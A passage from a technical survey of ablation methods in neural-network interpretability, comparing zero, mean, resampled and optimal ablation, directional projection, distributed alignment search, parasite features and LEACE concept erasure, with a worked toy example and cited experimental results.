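| Optimal | Any point with 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 6 | Any point with 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 | 1 | 29 |

In the original coordinates, the mean is the origin, so zero ablation gives an output of 1 and a loss of 29. The shift more than doubles that loss, although the network computes the same function. The other three rows would be the same in the original coordinates.

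The example also has more than one optimal constant, because the later computation depends only on 3x₁ + 2x₂. The mean is one of them because, as Li and Janson show, the mean is always optimal under a squared loss if the later computation is linear in the component's output. If the later computation isn't linear, the mean can be a poor choice.

A nonlinear change of coordinates can change the result of mean ablation, but not of resampling or optimal ablation. For example, if a component outputs the numbers 1 and 3 equally often, its mean output is 2. In cubed coordinates the mean is 14, which corresponds to about 2.41 in the original coordinates. Resampling in cubed coordinates gives 1 or 27, which correspond to 1 and 3. If the network's output is the component's original number, the optimal constant under squared loss is 2 in the original coordinates and 8 in the cubed ones, which are the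 same point.

### Whole outputs and single coordinates

The guarantees above apply when the researcher replaces the whole vector. When only one coordinate is set to its mean, the result depends on the choice of axes. In the running example, both x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have mean zero. Setting x₂ to its mean turns the activation (1, 2) into (1, 0), with output 4. In the alternative coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁), the same activation is (1, 1), and setting its second coordinate to its mean gives (1, 0). This is (1, 1) in the original coordinates, with output 6. The results of resampling or optimizing a single coordinate also depend on the choice of axes.

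A coding mistake can make a whole-component ablation depend on the choice of coordinates. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audits an existing program that was meant to zero one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. Each head produces 64 numbers, and an output matrix then mixes the numbers from all the heads in a layer. The program zeroed a block of 64 coordinates after the mixing, so it removed an arbitrary slice of the layer's combined output.

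Huang compared this with zeroing the head's own 64 numbers before the mixing. He measured how much each method lowered the log-probability of the correct word when the model completed a repeated sequence of four words. Across all 144 heads, the drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the five most important heads under one method were all different from the five under the other.

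Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. The method treats each coordinate separately, sorting its values into bins and replacing it with the center of the fullest bin. They reason that a neuron has a resting value and that moving it away from that value adds noise.

Replacing each coordinate of a component's output with its most common value gives a result that depends on the axes, like the coordinatewise median. Suppose the outputs are (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2). The most common values are 0 and 2, so the replacement is (0, 2). In the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁), the same outputs are (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so the replacement is (0, 1), which is also (0, 1) in the original coordinates. Pochinkov and colleagues applied this method to attention heads' outputs before the output matrix. The architecture allows any invertible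 linear map there, so the axes have no special status.

The peak was the best replacement value in some of their experiments but not in others. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. With half of the neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 percent to 51.3 with the peak, 49.7 with the mean, 48.0 with zero and 27.0 with the neurons' values on random characters. In the image model ViT, the peak, mean and zero gave indistinguishable results. In RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, zero and the mean did better than the peak when 90 percent of neurons were ablated. Most of the neurons had distributions centered near zero, which explains why these three values often gave similar results.

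### How far the mean is from zero

A component's output on an input x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is its mean and δ(x) is the variation around it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to compare the two most common ablations, zero ablation, which removes both parts, and mean ablation, which removes only δ(x). Their effects can therefore differ greatly only if μ is large enough to noticeably affect the later layers.

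Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a hidden state were this large. They were always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so zero was about 18 standard deviations from its mean. In LLaMA2-13B, zero was about 87 standard deviations from the mean.

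Sun and colleagues overwrote these numbers in the layer where they first appeared and let the model continue running. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity on WikiText | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity on WikiText | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
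| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations caused no drop. Sun and colleagues concluded that the massive activations act as fixed biases. The model depends on them, but they carry almost no information about the particular text. Zero ablation alone would have suggested that these four activations carry information vital to every prediction.

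This experiment changes individual coordinates, so it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream would spread each massive activation over many coordinates, leaving no single value to reset. But rotation preserves distances, so after any rotation the activations at these tokens would still be far from the origin and close to their own mean.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a much wider range of models and included the special token that normally begins a text. Setting massive activations to their means again left perplexity almost unchanged in nearly every model, but the earlier result for zeroing did not generalize. On WikiText, zeroing raised perplexity from 7.26 to 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, but from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B and only from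 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. They found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would break.

Vision models show the same contrast for whole tokens. Some image transformers include registers, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the picture. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced the registers in every layer and retested the model's features. In the small version of DINOv3, zeroing the registers cut classification accuracy from 62.0 to 25.4 percent. Replacing them with their means gave 62.1 percent, and replacing them with either random noise of matching mean and variance or registers from other images gave 62.0 percent.

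The model therefore needs typical register values in those positions, but for these tasks they don't have to come from the image being processed. Mean replacement can still do harm. When Parodi and colleagues applied it to the token that summarizes the whole image, accuracy fell to chance (0.1 percent), as it did with zero replacement.

### A head that mattered under only one recipe

The choice of replacement value can also reverse a conclusion about which component drives a feature. One informal experiment studied layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The experimenter ablated the layer's attention heads one at a time on 2,000 synthetic sequences containing a repetition and measured the feature's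 activation each time.

Setting the output of head 3 in layer 12 (L12H3) to zero cut the feature by 57 percent, but setting it to its mean raised the feature by 7 percent. L12H3 looked like the feature's source under zero ablation alone, yet no head changed the feature by more than about 14 percent under mean ablation. Ablating head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30 percent with either method.

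The experimenter's explanation was that zeroing the output puts the model in a state it never encounters in training. Another possibility is that the head's average output supports the feature. All the sequences used for the average contained a repetition, so mean ablation would preserve any signal common to repetitions. An average over ordinary text would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling, so it is better evidence about the methods than about the head.

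### When zero and the mean agree

Replacing a component's output with zero often gives similar results to replacing it with the mean. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero an arbitrary value and so reran their main experiments with the mean. They studied circuits, which are sets of components that account for a behavior, in five language models on six tasks. For circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward layers, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and none of the main findings changed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check on the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for math word problems. Using zero reduced performance by 40.6 percent and using the mean reduced it by 36.3 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between samples.

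When a component's mean activation is near the origin, as in the unshifted running example, zero and mean ablation make nearly the same change. This likely explains the results in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the mean activations were almost exactly zero, the drops under the two ablations had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. In GPT-2, where the means are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Calculating the means before an experiment takes little compute and shows whether the choice between zero and mean ablation is likely to matter.

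### The case for zero

An attention head or feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream, so setting that output to zero, unlike setting it to an average, is equivalent to removing the component. Zero is therefore the right comparison for someone who plans to delete the component, or who wants to rebuild a behavior from a few components without relying on constant outputs from the others.

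*Thinking Sparks!* also tested whether reasoning models still perform well on benchmarks after losing a set of heads. Its mean-ablation variants often barely distinguished between groups of heads. A large drop in performance under zero ablation is evidence there only that the model needs the heads when their output is removed completely.

Shifting the origin of the residual stream doesn't change what it means to zero a component's output, because the output is a displacement added to the stream, and a zero displacement stays zero. Inside the component, the meaning of zero can depend on the choice of coordinates at sites where the architecture doesn't fix the origin. For example, if a head's values include a bias, we can move its constant contribution into the layer's output bias without changing what the model computes. Zeroing the head removes that contribution in the original version but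 leaves it in the modified one, so "nothing supplied" means something different in each. This ambiguity doesn't arise in a model without such biases.

Even when zero doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, the later layers can handle it badly. Li and Janson point out that training can fix this. Dropout randomly sets activations to zero during training, so the later layers learn to treat zero as a missing signal. It also tends to spread each computation over many components, which makes the components harder to study separately.

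### Choosing among the other three

The mean, a resampled value and the optimal constant all pass the test for affine maps, so in ordinary use it doesn't distinguish among them. The resampled value and the optimal constant also pass for non-affine maps, but that is only a weak reason to prefer them, because few claims about a representation need to hold under so large a group of maps.

The mean can be a value that no input produces. In the running example the mean is (0, 0), while x₁ is always 1 or −1. A later layer that computes x₁² outputs 1 on every input without ablation, but 0 under mean ablation. This matters in practice because Pochinkov and colleagues found attention neurons whose values form two separate clusters.

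A resampled value is always one the component actually produces, but it comes from another input and pushes the model toward that input's output. Li and Janson call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the current input. In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component and is certain of one label for x and of the other for x′. If the component's information were only deleted, the sensible prediction would be 50 percent for each label. Inserting the value from x′ while the model processes x makes the model certain of the wrong label, so the log-probability loss becomes infinite. In the running example, spoofing is why resampling raises the loss by 58 and using the mean raises it by 29.

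Optimal ablation is meant to measure the effect of deleting a component with as little spoofing as possible. If a method draws its replacement independently of the input, its expected loss is the average of g(a), the expected loss when the replacement is the constant a, over the values it might draw. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so no such method has a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. Li and Janson argue that any loss above that minimum comes from spoofing.

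They tested this in 2024 on GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward layer separately. As a reference they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This changes little besides the information that matters for the task, but it requires a suitable matching sentence for every input.

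| Recipe | Average rise in loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11 percent of the loss with zero, 18 percent of the loss with resampled values and 33 percent of the loss with the mean. Li and Janson also searched for circuits of 1,000 connections that could do the task with everything else ablated. The loss was 62 percent lower with optimal constants than with means, and 88 percent lower than with resampled values.

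The optimal constant ranks components most like counterfactual ablation does, which is stronger evidence in its favor than its lower losses. It has the lowest loss by definition, so the lower losses do not by themselves show that it is better. Its drawbacks are that it depends on the task and the loss and takes training to find. On a narrow task, it can also supply whatever all the inputs have in common, as the mean may have done for L12H3. A component that contributes the same thing to every sentence in the test set will then look unimportant, even if the task would fail without it.

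How much the replacement value matters also depends on the test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares zero, the mean and resampling in two kinds of test. When the circuit was removed, the scores were 81, 74 and 75 percent, respectively. When the circuit was kept and everything else was replaced, the model kept 33 percent of its predictions with zero, 5 percent with the mean and 3 percent with resampling. The second kind of test replaces most of the network at once, so a claim that a circuit is sufficient needs support from more than one replacement value.

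Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain why even a single neuron can react so differently. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value that was otherwise nearly identical. For a neuron that takes one value on a prompt and another on its partner, let m be the midpoint and Δ the partner's value minus the prompt's. They place any replacement value v on a scale:

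λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

On a scale where the neuron's normal value is +1 and its value on the partner is −1, the midpoint, 0, favors neither answer. If a neuron is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, zero ablation on the true statement puts the neuron at −2, past the partner's value, so it more than reverses the signal. On the false statement, it puts the neuron at +2 and doubles the signal. The dataset mean is near 0 on average but can be far from 0 for a pair whose two values are close together, and a resampled value depends on which random input is drawn.

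Rescaling or shifting the neuron's values leaves λ the same as long as v changes along with m and Δ. Zero does not change with a shift, so its position on the scale, 2m/Δ, depends on the origin. But the neurons in these models are gated and their origin is fixed, so the uneven doses are not a coordinate artifact. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions in later layers, and 68 of them changed their contribution to the answer roughly in proportion to λ.

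A researcher with paired prompts can avoid the problem by replacing each activation with the midpoint between it and its partner's activation. Because the midpoint is an average of two activations, the intervention has the same effect under any affine change of coordinates. It also removes the difference between the two prompts exactly. Like counterfactual ablation, this works only for tasks where every input has a natural partner.

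## Removing or swapping one direction by projection

Replacing a component's whole output removes everything the output carries. A researcher who wants to remove one concept and keep the rest can instead change each activation along a single direction. The general formula is

h ↦ h − v · wᵀ(h − m) / (wᵀv),

and it leaves three things to choose:

- v, the direction to remove, which is the displacement along which activations move
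- w, the readout that measures how much of v an activation contains
- m, the reference point, which sets the level where activations end up

The fraction is the number of copies of v that separate h from m, as measured by w, and the formula subtracts that many. Applying w to the result gives wᵀh − wᵀ(h − m) = wᵀm, so the readout has the same value for every input. Rescaling v or w doesn't change the result, because the factor cancels. The only requirement is that wᵀv isn't zero.

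### Why the general formula passes the test

Under h′ = Ah + t, the direction is a displacement, so v′ = Av. The readout consists of probe weights, so w′ = A⁻ᵀw. The reference point is an activation, so m′ = Am + t. Then

w′ᵀv′ = wᵀA⁻¹Av = wᵀv

w′ᵀ(h′ − m′) = wᵀA⁻¹A(h − m) = wᵀ(h − m).

The fraction is therefore the same number in both coordinate systems, and the formula in the new coordinates gives

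Ah + t − Av · wᵀ(h − m) / (wᵀv) = A(h − v · wᵀ(h − m) / (wᵀv)) + t.

This is the original result written in the new coordinates.

A recipe for removing a direction passes the test for all affine maps if the v, w and m it computes from the data follow these three laws. Averages of activations follow the law for m, and differences between averages follow the law for v. The law for w is easier to break. Yao and colleagues point out that the weights of a probe fitted with the usual penalty on their squared size follow this law only under isometries. The readout that LEACE computes from covariances follows it under every affine map.

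### What directional ablation assumes

The most common version, directional ablation, is an orthogonal projection:

h ↦ h − v · (vᵀh) / (vᵀv).

This is the general formula with w = v and m = 0. It depends on the dot product because it uses a displacement as its own readout, and on the origin because it leaves out the reference point.

Under the first assumption, the recipe uses v′ = Av as its readout in the new coordinates. Converting this readout back to the old coordinates multiplies it by Aᵀ, which gives AᵀAv. The recipe still moves activations along v but measures them with AᵀAv instead of v. These two readouts agree up to scale for every v only if AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, meaning that A is a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform scaling.

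In the running example, the average activation is (0, 1) for label +1 and (0, −1) for label −1, so the difference is v = (0, 2). Orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero, which sends (1, 2) to (1, 0). In the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁), the direction is still (0, 2), but the activation (1, 2) becomes (1, 1). Orthogonal projection in these coordinates sends it to (1, 0), which is (1, 1) in the original coordinates.

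| Activation | Output | After ablation in original coordinates | Output | After ablation in alternative coordinates, converted back | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 8 | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | 6 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | (−1, 0) | −2 | (−1, −1) | −4 |
| (−1, −2) | −6 | (−1, 0) | −2 | (−1, −1) | −4 |

Both versions erase the label, since inputs that differ only in z now give the same output, but ablation in the original coordinates also removes part of x₁'s contribution. The network computes 5x₁ + 2z + 1. Ablation in the alternative coordinates removes only the label's contribution, leaving 5x₁ + 1. Ablation in the original coordinates leaves 3x₁ + 1, because x₂ also contains x₁. The average squared change in output is 4 in the alternative coordinates and 8 in the original ones, so a researcher working in the original coordinates would overestimate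 how much the label matters.

The alternative coordinates do better here because their readout, AᵀAv = (−2, 2), happens to be a multiple of (−1, 1), the weights that compute the label exactly. With w = (−1, 1), the general formula gives the better result in either coordinate system.

Directional ablation passes the test in an RMSNorm residual stream with the gains folded in, but passing doesn't make v a good measure of the concept. If the example's original coordinates were those of a residual stream, the projection would still damage x₁.

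The same formula covers several directions at once. Put them in the columns of a matrix V and their readouts in the columns of W, and the change becomes

h ↦ h − V(WᵀV)⁻¹Wᵀ(h − m),

with the same proof. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses the orthogonal version, W = V and m = 0, in two places. One procedure subtracts a set of shared directions from a steering vector before adding that vector to the model's activations. The other subtracts them from the activations themselves, at every layer and token. A steering vector is a displacement, so the first procedure needs no reference point and depends only on the dot product. The second depends on the origin as well.

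### Choosing the reference point

The shifted coordinates from the comparison of replacement values add 3 to the second coordinate, so the activation (1, 2) becomes (1, 5). Directional ablation sends it to (1, 0), which is (1, −3) in the original coordinates, and the output is −2 instead of 4. If the researcher uses the mean activation m as the reference point, m is now (0, 3) and ablation gives (1, 3). This is (1, 0) in the original coordinates, so the output is 4 again.

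Centering the activations this way removes the dependence on the origin but not on the dot product. In the table above, the mean is zero in both coordinate systems, and the two results still differ.

Ablating toward zero treats the zero vector as a state in which the behavior is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, see no justification for this, because most behaviors are typically present to some degree and typical activations are often far from the origin. Their objection applies even where the architecture fixes the origin. Marshall et al. propose measuring each activation as a displacement from a reference point with a known level of the behavior, such as the average over a chosen set of examples.

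In the running example, a good reference point works with the exact readout w = (−1, 1) but not with w = v. The reference point here is the average activation for label −1, m = (0, −1). With the exact readout, the formula sends (1, 2) to (1, 0), which is the activation the network computes for the same x₁ with label −1, and it leaves (1, 0) unchanged. With w = v, it sends (1, 2) to (1, −1), an activation that no input produces.

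Marshall and colleagues compared the methods on ten open-weight language models. Their affine method controlled the behavior they studied more consistently across prompts than adding a vector alone. In one recurrent model, ablation toward zero produced nonsense, while the version with a reference point kept the output coherent. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that ablation toward zero was too strong for that model.

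These results support using a nonzero reference point, but they provide little evidence about the readout, because the affine method still projects at right angles. In preliminary experiments, more sophisticated erasure methods such as LEACE did not make control more consistent and often made it worse, so a method that depends less on coordinates does not necessarily steer a model better.

### Swapping a direction's value between two inputs

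An interchange intervention can also act along one direction. Let h_b be the activation on a base input and h_s the activation on a source input. We remove the base's amount of v and put in the source's:

h_b − v · wᵀ(h_b − m) / (wᵀv) + v · wᵀ(h_s − m) / (wᵀv) = h_b + v · wᵀ(h_s − h_b) / (wᵀv).

The reference point cancels, so a swap never depends on the origin. The readout does not cancel.

For example, the base (1, 2) and the source (−1, 0) both have label +1, so swapping the label should change nothing. With v = (0, 2) and w = v, the swap copies x₂ and gives (1, 0), which has label −1 and lowers the output from 8 to 4. In the alternative coordinates, the two activations are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Their second coordinates are equal, so the same recipe leaves the base unchanged.

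### Distributed alignment search

Researchers often learn which direction to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of the test described earlier for whether a network implements an algorithm. DAS maps activations to the algorithm's variables with a rotation matrix R, which is learned by gradient descent while the network's weights stay frozen. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. One test used a small network that judges whether the objects are equal in both of two pairs or in neither. The algorithm first decides whether each pair is equal and then compares the two answers. DAS reached 100 percent, while two methods that matched variables to individual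 neurons reached 60 and 73 percent.

DAS doesn't need the concept to line up with neurons, but it still assumes that the coordinate axes are at right angles. For any invertible matrix R, swapping the first coordinate gives the swap formula with w equal to the first row of R and v equal to the first column of R⁻¹. If R is a rotation, R⁻¹ = Rᵀ, so the row and column contain the same numbers and w = v. The original definition of the swap allows any invertible function, but Geiger and colleagues use rotations and note that nonlinear functions are harder to implement efficiently. Later versions keep the orthogonal matrix, including those in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. The 2023 version also learns how many coordinates a variable needs.

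Training can't always make up for this restriction. In the running example, an exact swap of the label must ignore x₁, so its readout must be a multiple of (−1, 1). An orthogonal swap must also move activations along (−1, 1). For the base (1, 2) and the source (1, 0), which differ only in their label, it gives (2, 1) and an output of 9, but the correct output is 4. In the alternative coordinates, swapping the second coordinate gives the correct output for every pair. One-dimensional DAS can therefore find a perfect match in one version of this network but not in the other, although both compute the same function.

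More generally, every swap or removal with separate v and w is orthogonal in some coordinate system. If wᵀh is the first new coordinate and the others are independent linear measurements that are zero on v, then v lies along the first axis and the swap replaces only the first coordinate. Requiring an orthogonal projection therefore restricts the choice of v and w only once the coordinates are fixed. The architecture fixes them well enough in an RMSNorm residual stream, but not for the values in an attention head.

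### Allowing a separate readout

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible linear map plus a bias. The bias cancels in a swap for the same reason that m does. They trained small recurrent networks to read some number of tokens and then produce the same number of tokens. In one version of the task, the counted and produced tokens were identical.

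For that version, rotations gave a relatively poor match to a program that counts up during the first phase and down during the second. Linear maps raised the match above 95 percent, but they also gave over 95 percent for a different program, which counts up in both phases and compares the two totals. Grant and colleagues suggest this is because the first program's count is the difference between the second program's two counts, so a linear map can convert between them. They therefore don't conclude that these networks have a distinct variable for the single count. With linear maps, a third program reached only 89.4 percent.

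Searching over all invertible linear maps, instead of only rotations, makes the best possible score the same in any linear coordinates, but it also lets more algorithms fit.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how serious that drawback can be. One direction may separate inputs that have a feature from inputs that lack it, while moving along another direction changes the output. A swap can read from the first and write to the second even if the network never connects them. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

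They illustrate the idea with a subject's gender and a verb's number, which are unrelated in English. Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections leaves a normal language model's behavior unchanged. Yet a swap that reads the new neuron and writes to the direction for verb number makes "the woman" take "are" and "the man" take "is".

Their main theorem says when such a swap exists. Let p be a unit vector along the direction that separates the inputs, s a unit vector along the direction that controls the output, and ρ = pᵀs. The proof uses

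w = p and v = (1 − λρ)p + λs,

so wᵀv = 1. Each unit of difference between the two inputs along p then moves the activation along s by

g = ρ + λ(1 − ρ²).

If p and s aren't parallel, the choice of λ can make g any number at all. The swap needs g to be large enough that changing the feature always pushes the activation past the point where the output switches. It also needs g to be small enough that ordinary differences between inputs with the same feature do not. With activations centered along both directions, suppose that

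- the two groups of inputs lie beyond +a and −a along p, and members of one group differ by at most b;
- the output switches at +c and −c along s;
- no activation is farther than e from zero along s, or closer than f to a switching point.

Then any g between (e + c)/(2a) and f/b works. This condition does not require the feature to affect the output in the network's normal operation. Swapping between inputs that share the feature leaves the output unchanged, so the output matches the algorithm's answer only if it already did before the swap.

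A second theorem covers rotations, where the same direction must both measure the activation and determine which way it moves. The proof therefore combines p and s in equal amounts. A difference along p then moves the activation only half as far along s, and this movement can't be amplified. The theorem needs stricter conditions, namely that a exceeds c + e and that the spread within each group is small along both directions. Allowing only rotations makes parasite features harder to construct but doesn't rule them out. Where the architecture allows uneven stretching, this protection also depends on the coordinates, because stretching p makes a larger without changing the network's function.

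Sutter and colleagues experimented with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and swaps one of them.

For gender and verb number, this map worked better than a rotation in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. In Qwen2-1.5B, it shifted the log odds of the intended verb form by 2.83 at the best layer, compared with 2.03 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the best results were about equal, 2.46 for the map and 2.53 for a rotation, so a rotation was enough to make gender control the verb in that model.

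The other main experiment tested a variable that researchers might really propose. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and *MIB* includes the hypothesis that it computes whether to carry a one. If it does, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to do this reliably, but the more flexible map succeeded.

Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of swap to change the answer by n instead of ten, for each n from 1 to 9. Each swap worked at least 96.6 percent of the time. A carry can't change a sum by seven, for example, so these swaps can't reflect how the model adds. Success with ten is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the carry. Projecting out the learned two-dimensional plane left accuracy at 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for the intact model and an average of 99.12 percent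 after removing random planes. This result is weaker evidence than the swaps, since models can compensate for lost components.

They also moved activations to points across the learned plane and recorded the output at each. For real subject-verb number agreement, inputs already lie in the region that matches their output. For gender and for the carry, both groups of inputs lie in one region where the output doesn't change, and the swap pushes activations out of it. In the plots, the direction that separates the inputs is at right angles to the direction that changes the output. The regions are a better diagnostic than this angle, because the angle depends on the coordinates of the plane and whether the two groups share an output region does not.

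*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described a related illusion, in which the swap reads a difference that has no effect on later layers and writes to a direction that is normally dormant. Sutter and colleagues treat this illusion as a special case of a parasite feature. They also cite a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that a faithful representation need not be perpendicular to the directions that have no effect on later layers. The change-of-coordinates rules support that reply, because a linear change of coordinates can alter which directions are perpendicular to those directions without altering which displacements affect later layers.

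### Comparing a swap with copying the whole activation

A large effect can mislead even when the swap is orthogonal. Let Δ = h_s − h_b, and let q be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, copying the whole source activation changes the output by qᵀΔ, while an orthogonal swap along a unit vector d changes it by (qᵀd)(dᵀΔ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to qᵀΔ. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, conclude that a part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction.

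In the running example, copying (1, 0) over (1, 2) lowers the output by 4. Swapping only along (1, 1) lowers it by 5, because this leaves out the change along the perpendicular direction (−1, 1), which raises the output by 1. The larger effect doesn't mean that (1, 1) isolates the label better.

DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that just before the output, swapping a direction trained this way had a larger effect than copying the whole activation on almost all tasks. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect was three times as large. DAS also had a larger effect than the whole-activation copy at most sites inside the network. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces. Copying the whole activation, like resample ablation, doesn't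 depend on the coordinates, so it gives a fixed standard for judging a learned swap at any site.

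## Erasing a concept with covariances: LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) computes the direction, readout and reference point of the general removal formula from averages and covariances. If the activations vary in every direction, the edit is the same in all affine coordinates. LEACE is also based on an exact definition of concept erasure.

### When a linear classifier has nothing to learn

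A linear predictor turns an activation h into a score, wᵀh + b, and a loss function measures how badly the score fits the label z. If w = 0, the predictor is constant and gives every input the score b. Activations linearly guard a label if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. The definition in *LEACE* requires this for every loss that is convex in the score, such as squared error or the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression.

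For a label with two values, these three statements are equivalent:

1. The activations linearly guard the label.
2. The average activation is the same for both values of the label.
3. Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

The second statement implies the first because, by Jensen's inequality, averaging the scores within a class can't raise the average of a convex loss. Replacing every activation with its class average therefore can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class averages are equal, this replacement gives every input the same score, so the best constant predictor does at least as well as the original predictor.

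To get from the first statement to the third, code the label as 0 or 1, let p be the share of ones, and consider logistic regression. The best constant predictor gives every input the probability p. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is

E[(p − z)h] = −Cov(h, z).

If the covariance isn't zero, a small change in w lowers the loss, so the constant predictor was not the best linear one.

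The third statement implies the second because

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class averages. EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, derives this identity in a post on a later variant of the method. The factor p(1 − p) is positive, so zero covariance means equal averages. With more than two classes, z becomes a list with a 1 for the input's class and 0 elsewhere. The covariances then form a matrix C, the cross-covariance, with one column per class, and the equivalence still holds.

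This guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose an activation is a single number that takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in one class and 1, 1 and −2 in the other. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression learns nothing. Yet the rule "negative means the first class" classifies four of the six values correctly.

An affine edit has the form r(h) = Ph + b. If C is the covariance of the original activation h with the labels, then the covariance of the edited activation with the labels is PC. The edit therefore linearly erases the concept exactly when PC = 0, whatever b is. For a label with two values, this means P must map the difference between the class averages to zero.

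The condition doesn't depend on coordinates, because an affine change of coordinates turns each linear predictor into another linear predictor with the same scores. If activations guard a label in one such system, they guard it in all of them. The columns of C transform as displacements, so the change h′ = Ah + t turns C into AC.

### Deriving the smallest edit

Many matrices satisfy PC = 0, including P = 0, which erases the whole activation. LEACE picks the edit with the smallest mean squared change. We can measure the size of a change d with any inner product, which gives the squared length dᵀMd for some positive-definite matrix M.

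Any shift in the average activation μ adds to the mean squared change without helping erasure, so the best offset b keeps μ fixed, which gives r(h) = μ + P(h − μ).

In perpendicular axes that make M diagonal, the squared change is a weighted sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. Each row of P affects only one coordinate, and the condition PC = 0 applies to each row separately, so we can solve for each coordinate on its own. The solution is the linear function of the activation that is closest to that coordinate in mean square while having no correlation with the labels. The weight from M multiplies the objective but doesn't change which function is closest. The axes depend on M, but the closest uncorrelated function to a sum is the sum of the closest uncorrelated functions to its parts. Every choice of axes therefore gives the same matrix P, which is optimal for every inner product.

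We can find P by whitening the activations. Let Σ be their covariance matrix and W = Σ^(−1/2). The coordinates of u = W(h − μ) are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Any linear function of the centered activation has the form aᵀu, and the mean squared difference between two such functions is the squared Euclidean distance between their coefficient vectors. The covariance of aᵀu with the labels is aᵀWC. We therefore get the closest function to aᵀu that is uncorrelated with the labels by subtracting from a its orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WC.

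Write Π for the orthogonal projection onto those columns. LEACE then takes five steps:

1. Subtract the average: h − μ.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying by W.
3. Keep only the part that correlates with the labels by multiplying by Π.
4. Undo the whitening by multiplying by W⁻¹.
5. Subtract the result from h.

In one line, this is

r(h) = h − W⁻¹ΠW(h − μ).

If the label is a single number, C has one column c, and the formula simplifies to

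r(h) = h − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

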